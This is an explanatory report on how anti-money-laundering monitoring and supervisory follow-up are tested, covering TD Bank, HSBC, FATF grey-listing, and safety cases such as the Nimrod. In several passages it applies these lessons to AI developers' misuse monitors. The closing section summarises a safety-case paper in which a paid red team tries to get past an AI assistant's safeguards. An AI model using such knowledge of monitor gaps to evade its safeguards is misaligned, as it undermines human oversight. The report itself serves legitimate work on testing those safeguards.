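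Seeded tests show whether a rule works at its current threshold, but not whether the threshold is set at the right level. To check the level, testers look at activity on either side of it. Suppose a rule raises an alert at $10,000 in cash over five days. The tester reruns the rule on past data with an $8,000 threshold, draws a random sample of the extra alerts and mixes them with real ones so that investigators don't know which are which. If 20 in 100 of the real alerts should be reported but only one in 100 of the extra alerts should be, the threshold is probably reasonable. If 15 in 100 of the extra alerts should be reported, the bank is missing many cases it should report.

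The same test can show that a threshold is too low. If hardly any cases between $10,000 and $12,000 turn out to be suspicious, the bank could raise the threshold and give its investigators more time for better leads. Banks have a reason to prefer this test, since it reduces their work, while testing below the threshold usually adds to it. An examiner should therefore ask to see both. Neither test will reveal a type of laundering that no rule describes.

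### What a clean sample proves

Testers reread a random sample of closed alerts because there are too many to reread them all. If a share p of closed alerts contains a serious mistake, the chance that a random sample of n alerts contains none of these mistakes is (1 − p)^n. When testers find no serious mistakes in the sample, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for all but small samples.

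The last column of the table applies the limit to a bank that closes 70,000 alerts a year.

| Alerts sampled, no mistakes found | 95% upper limit on the mistake rate | Mistakes that could remain among 70,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 7,900 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 3,400 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 700 |

A sample of 25 alerts with no mistakes is still compatible with an overall rate of one mistake in every nine alerts. If the tester finds one mistake in a sample of 60 instead of none, the upper limit on the mistake rate rises from 4.9% to 7.7%.

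The formula assumes that the tester draws the sample at random from a complete list and recognises every mistake in the files. A sample that the bank's manager picked, or that came only from the best team, proves little about the rest. The result applies only to the period from which the alerts came. The formula also assumes that the sample is a small part of the total. If it isn't, the true limit is somewhat lower.

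Random samples often miss rare but serious failures. If one closed alert in 1,000 involved a trafficking ring, a sample of 300 would have only a 26% chance of including one. Testers therefore also pick cases deliberately, such as alerts about high-risk customers or alerts closed within two minutes. This is a better way to find faults, but testers can't use the results to estimate a failure rate for all alerts.

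A list of alerts leaves out every payment that didn't raise one, which is the most serious limit when testing monitoring. A tester could read all 70,000 files and find no mistakes, but still know nothing about a product that the software doesn't monitor.

### Who does the testing

American law requires every bank to arrange independent tests of its AML programme. FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program* allows internal auditors, outside auditors, consultants or other qualified people to do the work. A small bank without auditors may use its own qualified staff, provided they aren't involved in the function they test. A consultant who wrote the bank's policies or trained its staff has a conflict of interest, because they would partly be testing their own work. FFIEC tells examiners to check that the testers are independent and that the tests assess whether the whole programme is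 adequate.

Examiners also use these tests to save time. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has procedures for community banks under which examiners may look more or less closely depending on how far they can rely on the independent testing (OCC, 2025). This is sensible when the testing is good, but if the testers overlooked something, the examiner is more likely to overlook it too.

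### TD Bank

TD Bank, the American subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, had monitoring software, annual assessments of what the software covered, an audit department and regular reports on its backlogs. On 10 October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to fail to maintain a lawful anti-money-laundering programme and to fail to file accurate reports of large cash transactions. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank's automated system left 92% of transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024.

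FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) gives the fullest account of how this happened. TD Bank admitted only the facts in its plea agreements, and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings. When the bank installed its monitoring system in 2008, it used some of the vendor's standard rules without considering whether they suited its products. The largest gap was in monitoring the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries wages, bill payments and many other transfers between American banks. The system lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98% of domestic ACH transactions. It also missed nearly all checks and similar instruments, and about half of other funds transfers.

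Staff had noticed that the bank was not monitoring domestic ACH payments. In 2012 AML employees proposed a rule for them, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 reported "no active ACH monitoring" for these payments. Later assessments wrongly stated that the system covered ACH, when it covered only the small international part. Nobody corrected the mistake because the bank never tested which types of transaction the system covered. In 2017 the bank rated the group of products that included ACH as high risk, and in 2018 it lowered the rating to medium without recording a reason. When a regulator eventually found the gap, the bank replied that it had historically considered ACH low risk, but could not find documents to support this.

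Managers also knew that investigators did not typically monitor the checks. The officer in charge of AML compliance was told so in 2017, and a compliance manager repeated the point in 2020, adding that "we see a lot of ML [money laundering] in this space".

External reviews found that the bank's monitoring system did not adequately cover all types of transaction. In 2018 internal auditors reported that the relevant rules omitted some countries the bank itself considered high-risk. Managers responded by approving only changes that would not increase the number of false alarms, so staff could remove countries from the rules but not add any. In 2020 the auditors rated the AML function high-risk, partly because half of the mandatory reviews of monitoring rules had been outstanding for three years. Despite these findings, FinCEN judged the independent testing insufficient because it had missed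 material gaps.

Regulators had also warned the bank in 2013, when FinCEN and the OCC penalised it for failing to report suspicious activity in a Ponzi scheme. FinCEN attributed the failure partly to poor training. Between 2018 and 2023 the bank processed more than $300 million for another Ponzi scheme. It began to report that activity only after the police asked about it in 2021, and at first reported about 1% of the activity.

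TD Bank changed its monitoring rules very little. The Justice Department found that it added no rules from 2014 to 2022, although FinCEN recorded a dozen additions between 2013 and 2015, mainly for terrorist financing and foreign transactions. Staff proposed six more between 2017 and 2021, but the bank introduced none of them in those years. It froze changes while it upgraded the monitoring software, which took until December 2019, and again while it prepared to replace the software. The replacement did not begin operating until August 2024.

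Cost was a large part of the explanation. In self-assessments, the heads of AML listed developing the programme within a "flat cost paradigm" as an accomplishment. By 2018 the bank had more than 70,000 overdue alerts. A year later a senior executive called the situation "really concerning", and the global head of AML responded partly by looking for ways to reduce "review or investigative rigor". The bank used extra staff, overtime and contractors to bring the backlog to "green" on its status reports in 2020. Employees complained that the contractors' work was shoddy, and the green status covered only transactions that had raised an alert.

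In 2011 managers at TD Bank paused a rule on large cash deposits by businesses, and it stayed off for at least ten years. As a result, the system failed to raise more than 150 alerts about a group of companies that, like Fowler Oldfield, claimed to trade in precious metals. Another customer, supposedly a New York clothing company, handled $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter, including during the pandemic. An analyst highlighted it in a regular report on the bank's largest cash customers, but the AML officer's only comment in that period was to ask for the report quarterly instead of monthly. The company had links to Da Ying Sze, whose network moved more than $400 million through the bank. According to the Justice Department, three laundering networks moved a total of more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, one of them with help from five employees.

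In August 2023, managers comparing the old software with its replacement saw how much the old software missed. Over the next six months, executives received at least four presentations on the difference, including one that put the extra coverage at $220 billion a month. The executives did not tell the regulators or add temporary controls. The bank began to act only after one of its regulators learned of the gap.

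The Justice Department imposed a criminal penalty of $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of $452.4 million on TD Bank, ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported. FinCEN's penalty was $1.3 billion, the OCC's $450 million and the Federal Reserve's $123.5 million, but the bank could count the OCC and Federal Reserve penalties towards the others. By law the fine can reach $500,000 for each day without a working AML programme, and the Justice Department counted every day from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023. Monaco said in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea* that the department had never sought the maximum daily fine before. The bank also accepted outside monitors and a cap of $434 billion on its American banking assets, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). FinCEN required a review of past transactions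 to find the reports the bank should have filed.

### Why coverage comes first

If suspicious payments made up the same share of every type of payment, a system that monitored 8% of payments could catch at most 8% of the suspicious ones, even with perfect rules and investigators. A mediocre system that monitored 90% of payments and flagged half of the suspicious ones it monitored would catch 45%. TD Bank did not necessarily miss 92% of the laundering, because much ACH traffic consists of wages and household bills, and employees could also refer customers to the AML team by hand. A bank may have good reason to leave some payments unmonitored, but it needs an analysis to support the decision, and TD Bank had none.

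Testing coverage would also have taken little work. A tester could have picked three payments at random from the bank's ledgers and looked for them in the monitoring software. If 92% of payments by number were missing, the tester would have had about a one in 2,000 chance of finding all three. Reviewing even 300 clean alert files would have told the tester nothing about the missing payments. A regulator testing an AI developer's misuse monitor could start the same way, by picking conversations from every product, including internal tools and business accounts, and checking whether the monitor examined them.

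A monitoring rule can cover a payment service and still rarely trigger an alert. TD Bank told at least one regulator that its existing rules covered Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, but did not describe their thresholds. One rule applied when a personal account received at least $10,000 in five business days. Zelle's limits were $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days, so a single sender would have triggered an alert only by sending the daily maximum four times within five business days, which would have used up the 30-day limit. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from such rules. A tester would have seen the problem by comparing the thresholds with the payment limits, before running any data. Staff had asked for rules designed for Zelle soon after its launch in 2017, but the bank did not introduce one until February 2023.

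### The dispute over an "effective" programme

Banks and regulators disagree about what makes an AML programme effective. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, argued in a 2019 statement that supervisors paid too much attention to technical compliance. It proposed judging a bank on whether it obeyed the law, gave government agencies highly useful information in priority areas and had reasonable controls based on its risks. Under this proposal, a bank that sent the police 50 useful reports about human trafficking would get more credit than one that sent 5,000 useless reports on time. But a report's usefulness depends partly on what the police do with it, and banks often don't find out. A small bank with low-risk customers may also have little to report.

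FinCEN asked for comments on a similar definition in 2020. In 2024 it proposed a rule requiring programmes to be "effective, risk-based, and reasonably designed", with a formal risk assessment process and board oversight. In the 86 comments, a number of respondents said this would add a burden without making programmes more effective, and several asked FinCEN to clarify that effective didn't mean perfect. FinCEN withdrew the proposal and published a new one in April 2026.

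Under the new proposal, FinCEN (2026) would consider a programme effective if the bank had established it properly and maintained it, which means implementing it "in all material respects". These conditions resemble the auditors' tests of design and operation. Neither requires the programme to reduce laundering or produce more useful reports. FinCEN's director would consider the usefulness of a bank's information when deciding whether to take action against it, but a programme could meet the definition even if no investigator opened any of the bank's reports. This seems inconsistent with FinCEN's stated aim of concentrating on outcomes. FinCEN defends its approach by saying that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. A bank also has more control over its own procedures than over the amount of crime.

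The proposal would also make it harder to punish a bank for implementing its programme poorly. Once a bank had properly established its programme, FinCEN and the banking agencies could take significant action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to implement it. The banking agencies would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking such action. TD Bank's conduct would almost certainly still qualify, since FinCEN's examples of such failures include consistently ignoring warnings and using monitoring systems that miss material volumes or types of transactions. The proposal would not change criminal liability.

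FinCEN seems not to have issued a final programme rule by early December 2026, so the existing rules still apply. The comment period on its proposal closed on 9 June, and a final version would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued it, according to K2 Integrity (2026), a consultancy. The OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator issued matching proposals in the spring, and the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). On 17 November FinCEN proposed separate changes to the rules on customer checks, which the FDIC (2026) welcomed as giving banks more flexibility to focus on the greatest threats.

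### Do examiners reward paperwork?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in October 2025 that supervision too often involved a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". The complaint is plausible, because an examiner can see at once that a report was two days late or that a policy lacks a signature, but needs data, time and technical skill to find out whether the bank would notice the repair shop's transfers. A bank that expects criticism for missing documents will assign people to write them, and those people will have less time to investigate customers.

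FinCEN accepts much of this but says its proposal does not permit "paper programs" that satisfy the rule on their face but achieve little. For example, if testing shows that a new activity is high-risk and the bank keeps treating it as low-risk, FinCEN would not consider the programme reasonably designed, however good the documents were.

TD Bank's records show both the limits and the value of reviewing documents. Its coverage assessments stated that the system monitored ACH payments, but nobody had checked. The missing reason for the lower risk rating was still a useful clue, and an examiner could have found it only by asking for documents. FinCEN now wants examiners to respect a bank's reasonable judgements about its own risks while checking that those judgements follow from a sound assessment. How well this works will depend on whether examiners still ask for the analysis behind a rating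 when a bank says a product is low-risk.

Examiners also often cannot tell a systemic failure from an "isolated, technical, or immaterial" one without further tests. In July 2023 TD Bank discovered that its data wrongly listed the United States as the destination of about 7% of its outgoing international wires. The error had prevented the monitoring rules from raising alerts on money going to high-risk countries, and the bank believed it might have existed for ten years. Without those facts, it would look like a clerical error.

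## How supervisors decide that a deficiency has been fixed

A bank that finds an error like TD Bank's mislabelled wires may need only a few days to correct the data. Its supervisor then has to decide whether to close the finding, which means accepting that the deficiency no longer exists and ending the follow-up. Closing a finding too early takes the pressure off the bank to correct the fault, while closing it too late keeps staff busy proving that they have fixed it. American bank regulators now worry more about closing too late, and they ask for less proof before closing a finding than they did ten years ago.

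### From finding to closure

The OCC calls a formal finding a matter requiring attention. Under its current manual, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners write up each finding under five headings: concern, cause, consequence, corrective action and commitment.

Suppose a bank launches a payment app and forgets to give its transfers a code, so the monitoring software never checks them. The concern is the missing coverage, and the consequence is that launderers can use the app unnoticed. The cause is harder to find, and if the examiners can't identify it, they must direct the managers to look for it. Perhaps product teams at this bank can launch a service without telling the anti-money-laundering staff. Adding the missing code would then fix this app but leave later products open to the same gap. To fix the cause, the bank would have to delay every launch until somebody had checked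 the codes.

The corrective action has to be timely and measurable. Examiners tell the bank what it must address but may not prescribe in detail how to address it. The bank's managers commit to a timetable and name the people responsible, within 30 days if they couldn't do so during the examination.

A supervisor that checks only whether a company has completed its remedial plan can miss deficiencies that the plan does not cover. In 2016, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) closed a finding about cybersecurity at Freddie Mac, a company it supervises that buys mortgages from lenders. It did so after deciding that Freddie Mac had completed its planned work, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHFA OIG Issues Heavily Redacted Report on GSE Cybersecurity* (2018). The agency's inspector general, FHFA OIG (2018), later found that the company's three remedial plans had not addressed all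 the deficiencies.

When a bank has finished the work, the OCC lists the finding as "pending validation". Examiners then have to determine that the bank made the changes and that they are effective. For the payment app, a test transfer that raised an alert would be implementation evidence, and a few months of properly investigated alerts would be operating evidence. If the bank misses its deadline, or the repair does not work, the finding becomes past due. The OCC can then escalate it to an enforcement action. For an overdue violation of the Bank Secrecy Act, the law may require a cease-and-desist order.

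Many weaknesses never enter this process. Under a joint rule that the OCC and the FDIC issued in August 2026, which OCC (2026) summarises, examiners may make a formal finding only if a practice threatens or has caused material financial harm, or breaks the law. The OCC intends to use formal findings only for substantive violations, such as systemic ones. It notes lesser violations in an appendix, and its examiners may not track whether the bank corrects them. Examiners can acknowledge a weakness below the threshold in a "supervisory observation", but they may not ask for a plan or suggest that they expect action.

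### Proof that a repair lasts

The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2014) used "pending validation" differently, for work that the bank had finished but that had not yet run long enough to demonstrate sustained performance. The OCC closed a finding only after validating that the repair was effective and sustainable. Waiting made sense because a control may work for the first few weeks only while senior managers are watching it or temporary staff are helping, like those TD Bank brought in to clear its backlog. Supervisors also can't judge some repairs until a particular event occurs. The new check on product launches, for example, does nothing until the bank launches another product.

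How long a supervisor should wait before accepting that a fault is fixed depends on how often it used to appear. Suppose the data feed to a bank's monitoring software failed at random, about once every six months on average. Even if the bank repaired nothing, the chance of three months without a failure would be e^(−3/6), or about 61%. That chance falls to 5% only after 18 months, three times the average gap between failures. For a fault that used to appear once a day on average, the same calculation gives three days.

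Testers can shorten the wait by trying to trigger the fault, for instance by sending made-up payments through the feed every hour or staging a mock product launch. AI developers will often need such tests, because a developer that replaces its models every few months may retire a safeguard before 18 months are up. However, testers can only try to trigger the failures they have thought of.

American regulators no longer require the wait. In October 2025, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) gave the Federal Reserve's examiners new instructions on closing findings. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced those instructions in April 2026. The table compares both versions with the OCC's old and new rules.

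| Rules | Who validates the repair | Proof that it lasts | If the fault returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC, 2014 | OCC examiners | Required before closure | Repeat finding, within five years |
| Federal Reserve, October 2025 | The bank's internal audit, unless examiners rate it unsatisfactory | Examiners monitor it after closure | Examiners hold the bank accountable |
| Federal Reserve, April 2026 | The bank's internal audit, if its validation satisfies examiners | Examiners should not test for it | New finding or stronger action |
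| OCC, August 2026 | Examiners, relying substantially on internal audit if they rate it satisfactory | Examiners must not wait for it | Repeat finding, within three years |

The Federal Reserve's first version moved the check on whether a repair lasts from before closure to after it. The second version dropped the instruction to monitor and told examiners not to test whether a repair lasts. A bank still faces a new finding if its repair fails, but someone has to notice the failure first. That may happen quickly if the fault causes immediate losses. Faults in anti-money-laundering monitoring are harder to notice, because a system that misses suspicious payments raises fewer alerts, and it looks as if there are fewer suspicious payments to catch.

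### Relying on the bank's own auditors

Internal auditors are employees who check the work of other departments. Before a bank presents a repair to its regulator, they test whether the repair is well designed and works in practice, according to the trade magazine ACAMS Today. They are independent of the people who did the work, but they depend on the bank for their pay and careers.

Under the April principles, the Federal Reserve's examiners assess the validation done by a bank's auditors and rely on it if it is satisfactory. They do their own validation only if the audit function is ineffective or missing, or has not validated the fix. The OCC's examiners must also do their own if the auditors have done none, and they can't make a bank add validation to its audit plan just to avoid doing it themselves.

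Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defends a narrower focus for supervision generally. Bowman (2026) told Congress that a review of all outstanding findings found that many concerned procedures or documentation rather than threats to a bank's soundness. In her view, these findings diverted banks and examiners from material financial risks. If she is right, retesting every repair wastes effort for both banks and examiners. Sweet (2025) reported that industry trade groups praised the new principles.

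Some evidence also suggests that the old process was slow. In *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026), the Federal Reserve's inspector general examined 15 findings at 13 large institutions. Six came from reviews that compared several banks at once. Supervisors took several months to close five of those six after the banks submitted their proof, and if a repair had been defective, the problem could have worsened in the meantime. But the inspector general mainly blamed supervisors who left the decision until the next annual review, and staff also complained about layers of approval. The Federal Reserve could have fixed both problems without giving up its own tests.

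Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, objected that the bank's auditors would "essentially displace" validation by examiners. In *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, Barr (2025) pointed to FHFA, which had tried something similar with Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae. According to FHFA OIG's *FHFA Requires the Enterprises’ Internal Audit Functions to Validate Remediation* (2018), the agency made the companies' auditors validate fixes for serious deficiencies but gave its examiners no guidance on when to use that work. A companion report (FHFA OIG, 2018) explained that examiners received a closure package documenting the auditors' tests and could do further work of their own. Barr complained that examiners sometimes accepted the auditors' validation without doing any further work.

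The Federal Reserve's April version partly addresses this objection, since examiners now have to assess each validation as well as the auditors' general rating. But examiners still see only what the auditors chose to test and write down. The rating may also be old, because the Federal Reserve reviews audit functions roughly every three years. Its inspector general suggested more frequent reviews now that so much depends on them. Examiners could also repeat a small random share of the auditors' tests, which would take much less work than repeating them all and would give the auditors a reason to be careful.

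### When the fault returns

A fault that returns after a finding is closed usually means the bank treated a symptom or let the repair lapse. The OCC therefore labels a finding as a repeat, but now only if it raised substantially the same problem in the past three years, down from five in its 2014 rules. If a monitoring gap reopens four years after the OCC raised it, the bank would get a "new" finding, so the number of repeat findings can fall even if banks haven't improved.

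A new finding also starts with a new plan and a new deadline. If the supervisor reopens the old finding instead, the first question is why the earlier repair failed. FHFA's inspector general reopened a recommendation it had made to FHFA. The agency had agreed to make sure that the audit committees of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac received findings promptly, and it revised its guidance. But the guidance did not require managers to certify that they had passed the findings on, so FHFA still couldn't be sure that the committees received them.

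In August 2026 the OCC also deleted its enforcement manual's appendix on banks with persistent weaknesses. The OCC now ends an enforcement order once a bank reaches "substantial compliance", even if minor, isolated requirements remain unmet. This seems reasonable for a missing signature, but examiners can't always tell at the time whether an unmet requirement is minor.

### How FATF follows up on a country

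FATF has to make the same decision about whole countries. Each fifth-round report comes with a roadmap that lists Key Recommended Actions, which are due within three years. FATF rates each action as fully, largely, partly or not addressed, and it expects every country to fully or largely address all of them. As in the evaluation itself, promises and draft laws generally don't count.

Under the procedures that FATF published in 2022 and has since amended, how closely anyone checks a country's progress depends on how well it did in its evaluation. A country with good grades goes into regular follow-up and assesses its own progress. FATF circulates what the country reports about effectiveness but does not analyse it. A country with moderate grades on six or more of the eleven outcomes, or a low grade on any, goes into enhanced follow-up, in which experts from other countries examine the evidence.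 Weak technical grades can also put a country in enhanced follow-up.

Under those thresholds, Austria, with eight moderate grades, and Belgium, with nine, would face at least the expert analysis. Malaysia had only five moderate grades and no weak technical grades, so it would report on itself. Unless it admitted to falling short, outside experts might not examine its weak controls on non-financial businesses until the next evaluation.

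FATF refers the weakest countries to its International Co-operation Review Group. A country qualifies if, for example, it has a low grade on six or more outcomes, or is partially compliant or non-compliant with at least 15 Recommendations. The group prioritizes countries with at least $5 billion in financial assets. A referred country has about a year to work on its roadmap before it reports back. If it hasn't fully or largely addressed the roadmap's actions, FATF agrees a revised plan with the government and adds the country to its public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", which outsiders call the grey list.

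FATF removes a country from the grey list only after checking its reforms on site. It first makes an "initial determination" that the country has substantially completed its plan, then sends a team. According to the June statement on the grey list (FATF, 2026), the visit must confirm that implementation of the reforms "has begun and is being sustained" and that the political commitment to continue remains in place. Under the 2022 procedures, a team of at least five normally spends two days in the country and meets officials, private firms and a minister.

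FATF determined in 2014 that Syria and Yemen had completed their action plans, but both were still on its list 12 years later because the security situation had prevented a visit. FATF thus puts the burden of proof on the country even when the country is not at fault for the missing evidence.

The check has two weaknesses. Each team member should have taken part in the regular discussions with the country, so the team knows the plan well but is partly checking a judgement it helped to make. Two days is too short to read many case files, so most of the evidence has to come from the progress reports. The visit can only test whether officials and firms describe the same system.

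### Namibia's way off the grey list

By January 2024, Namibia had addressed 59 of the 72 action items set before the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) decided whether to list it. It seemed to have passed the test of technical compliance but had made progress on only five of the eleven outcomes, according to Namibia Economist's *Shiimi sketches progress on avoiding greylisting by the Financial Action Task Force*. FATF put the country on the grey list on 23 February 2024 because of concern about effective implementation, as Bank of Namibia's *Namibia FATF Grey Listing* (2024) explained. Finishing most of the items did not prevent the listing, because the remaining 13 included much of what would show that the system worked.

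FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2024) records that countries without an imminent deadline may postpone their progress reports, and that Namibia did so in June 2024. allAfrica's *Namibia Addresses Four of 13 Greylisting Issues* (2025) reported that Namibia had addressed four of its 13 deficiencies by February 2025 and had until May 2026 to deal with the rest. In February 2026 FATF made an initial determination that Namibia had substantially completed its plan. The head of Namibia's Financial Intelligence Centre announced that the country had fixed all 13 deficiencies, according to The Brief (2026), but Namibia stayed on the list until June 2026, when FATF removed it and Algeria after successful visits to both countries.

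In its statement, FATF credits Namibia with eight reforms of very different kinds. Approving an amended counter-terrorism strategy produces a document. Giving the financial intelligence unit more money, staff and training shows that the country has provided resources, but not what the unit does with them. Inspecting firms and penalising those that break the rules comes closer to evidence that the controls operate, as does "demonstrating" that the police and prosecutors can handle laundering cases effectively. The statement gives no number of inspections, penalties or convictions and does not mention any fall in money laundering.

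Namibia was removed from the list only four months after the initial determination. It had dealt with four deficiencies by February 2025, so some reforms had run for much longer. But for the last reforms it completed, "being sustained" can't have meant more than a few months of operation and a political promise. A few months may be enough to show that inspectors are visiting firms, but a complicated laundering case can take years to reach court. FATF asked Namibia to keep working with its regional body to sustain the improvements. If a country backslides after leaving the list, other members can nominate it for a new review without waiting for the next evaluation.

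### Reviews of past transactions

Closing a finding concerns how the control will work from then on. To find out what the control missed while it was faulty, a supervisor can order a lookback, in which the bank searches its old records. If the payment app ran unmonitored for two years, the bank would apply its new rules to the transfers from those years and report the suspicious ones. The results also help test the repair, because if the new rules don't flag customers whom the police have since caught, the bank has not fixed its monitoring. An AI developer that keeps its logs could run a new misuse monitor over old conversations and count the cases of misuse that the previous monitor missed.

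Lookbacks can be expensive because people have to read many of the files. The OCC now allows them only in certain cases, such as a systemic problem or widespread fraud, and a senior official must approve each one. If a bank failed to detect or report suspicious activity, the review normally covers one year or less, though the OCC permits longer reviews in special circumstances. The one-year limit keeps costs down, but it would have missed most of the damage at TD Bank, where a rule on large cash deposits was switched off for at least ten years. The OCC can also require a bank to use an independent consultant if, for example, the bank has tried to conceal the problem.

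### Independent monitors and the HSBC case

A monitor is an outsider, often a former prosecutor, who checks a company's repairs over several years, usually as part of a settlement with the authorities. The company pays the monitor, but the monitor reports to the authorities. Many monitorships come with a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file criminal charges and later drop them if the company meets its obligations. A monitor has a large team and enough time to follow a repair from the plan to its daily operation, the kind of sustained check that American bank examiners no longer do.

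HSBC, a global bank based in London, signed a five-year agreement of this kind with the Department of Justice in December 2012. The bank admitted that its American subsidiary had failed to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the subsidiary. From 2006 to 2009, the subsidiary gave Mexico its lowest risk rating and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican business. HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties. Its monitor, the former New York prosecutor Michael Cherkasky, began work in July 2013 and also reviewed the bank for the Financial Conduct Authority.

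In April 2015 prosecutors told the court that Cherkasky had found progress but considered it too slow, with particular problems in the bank's culture and technology. In early 2017 HSBC disclosed that he still had significant concerns about the pace of the work and weaknesses in the bank's controls. He had also not certified that the bank had carried out the measures in the agreement. The agreement nevertheless expired on schedule that December, and the Justice Department moved to dismiss the charges.

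In December 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority fined HSBC's main British subsidiary £63.9 million for serious weaknesses in its transaction monitoring between March 2010 and March 2018. That period includes all five years of the American agreement. Until 2014 the subsidiary had not considered whether its monitoring rules covered the relevant risks. It did not properly test and update the rules' thresholds, some of which made it almost impossible to detect anything suspicious. It also failed to check that the data reaching the software were complete and accurate.

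The fine does not show that the monitor was wrong. His evidence had established that HSBC was improving its policies and controls, which is consistent with the British case, since the bank started to review the coverage of its rules in 2014. He had not established that monitoring worked across the group, and as of early 2017 he had declined to certify even that the bank had taken the agreed measures. The agreement ended because its term ran out and prosecutors chose not to extend it or pursue the charges, a decision that did not depend on proof that every monitoring system worked.

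In July 2017 an appeals court overturned an order to release one of Cherkasky's reports. The full reports remained confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether he had found the British faults. Either the authorities let the agreement lapse while they knew of serious deficiencies, or several years of independent review had missed faults in the rules, thresholds and data of one of the group's largest subsidiaries. Prosecutors could avoid letting an agreement lapse despite known deficiencies by making it run until the monitor certifies the controls instead of until a fixed date. But a monitor whom the bank pays would then have a reason to put off certification indefinitely.

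## How a safety case connects a safeguard to evidence

In industries that use safety cases, a company must argue that its system is safe, normally before the system starts running, and the regulator can challenge each step of the argument. The burden of proof is on the party that holds the records, as in a FATF evaluation. HSBC's monitor, by contrast, started work after the bank had admitted its failures, and outsiders never learned how well the bank's controls worked by the time the monitoring ended.

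An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The offshore industry adopted safety cases after a public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended them. New regulations extended them to British military aircraft in September 2002. Under the Ministry of Defence's definition, a safety case's argument must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Google DeepMind uses the same definition for AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

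### The parts of the argument

Suppose the operator of a gas platform claims that its crew would survive a gas leak. This top claim depends on several sub-claims: the sensors detect gas within ten seconds, the valves then shut, and the crew can reach a shelter before the gas ignites. The argument is the operator's explanation of why these sub-claims together would be enough to support the top claim. The evidence is whatever supports each sub-claim, such as test records for the valves. The operator also relies on unproven assumptions, such as that no leak will exceed a certain size. Counter-evidence is anything that casts doubt on the claim, such as a valve that stuck last winter. An honest operator includes it and explains why the claim still holds.

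This layout lets a regulator see what each claim depends on. If the valves are unreliable, the top claim fails, no matter how good the evidence about the sensors is.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a bay without a fire suppression system. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

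The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had listed a fire at that pipe as hazard H73. But it left 40% of all the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both, according to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards on paper and rated H73 "tolerable". The safety case was complete by March 2005, but the pipe was still hot and the bay still had no fire suppression.

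There was also evidence that the aircraft was unsafe, which nobody used properly. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks, and in November 2004 the same kind of duct had ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, an assumption that leads people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Writers set out to argue that a system was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. The engineers who maintained the Nimrod aircraft had no part in writing its safety case, and few knew that it existed. Haddon-Cave still considered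 safety cases "invaluable", but he wanted them shorter, written with the people who operate the equipment, and renamed "risk cases". He also agreed with the York academics John McDermid and Tim Kelly that a safety case should claim "the risks are controlled" and show where work remains. A regulator reading an AI developer's safety case could therefore start by looking for a list of open hazards, and be suspicious if there isn't one.

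### A worked example for an AI assistant

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could give substantial help to a novice who wanted to cause large-scale harm, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The top-level claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths a year.

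Three sub-claims support the main claim. The first is that the only serious danger is the assistant helping novices along one known route. The second is that the safeguards, together with the developer's rules for responding to new attacks, keep the added risk on that route below the limit. The third is that the safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

To support the second sub-claim, the developer measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would probably need to make. The developer then pays a group of people, called a red team, to act as attackers and try to get answers to these requests. The developer times each member and scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the same model without safeguards. This produces a curve for each member, showing how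 many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours.

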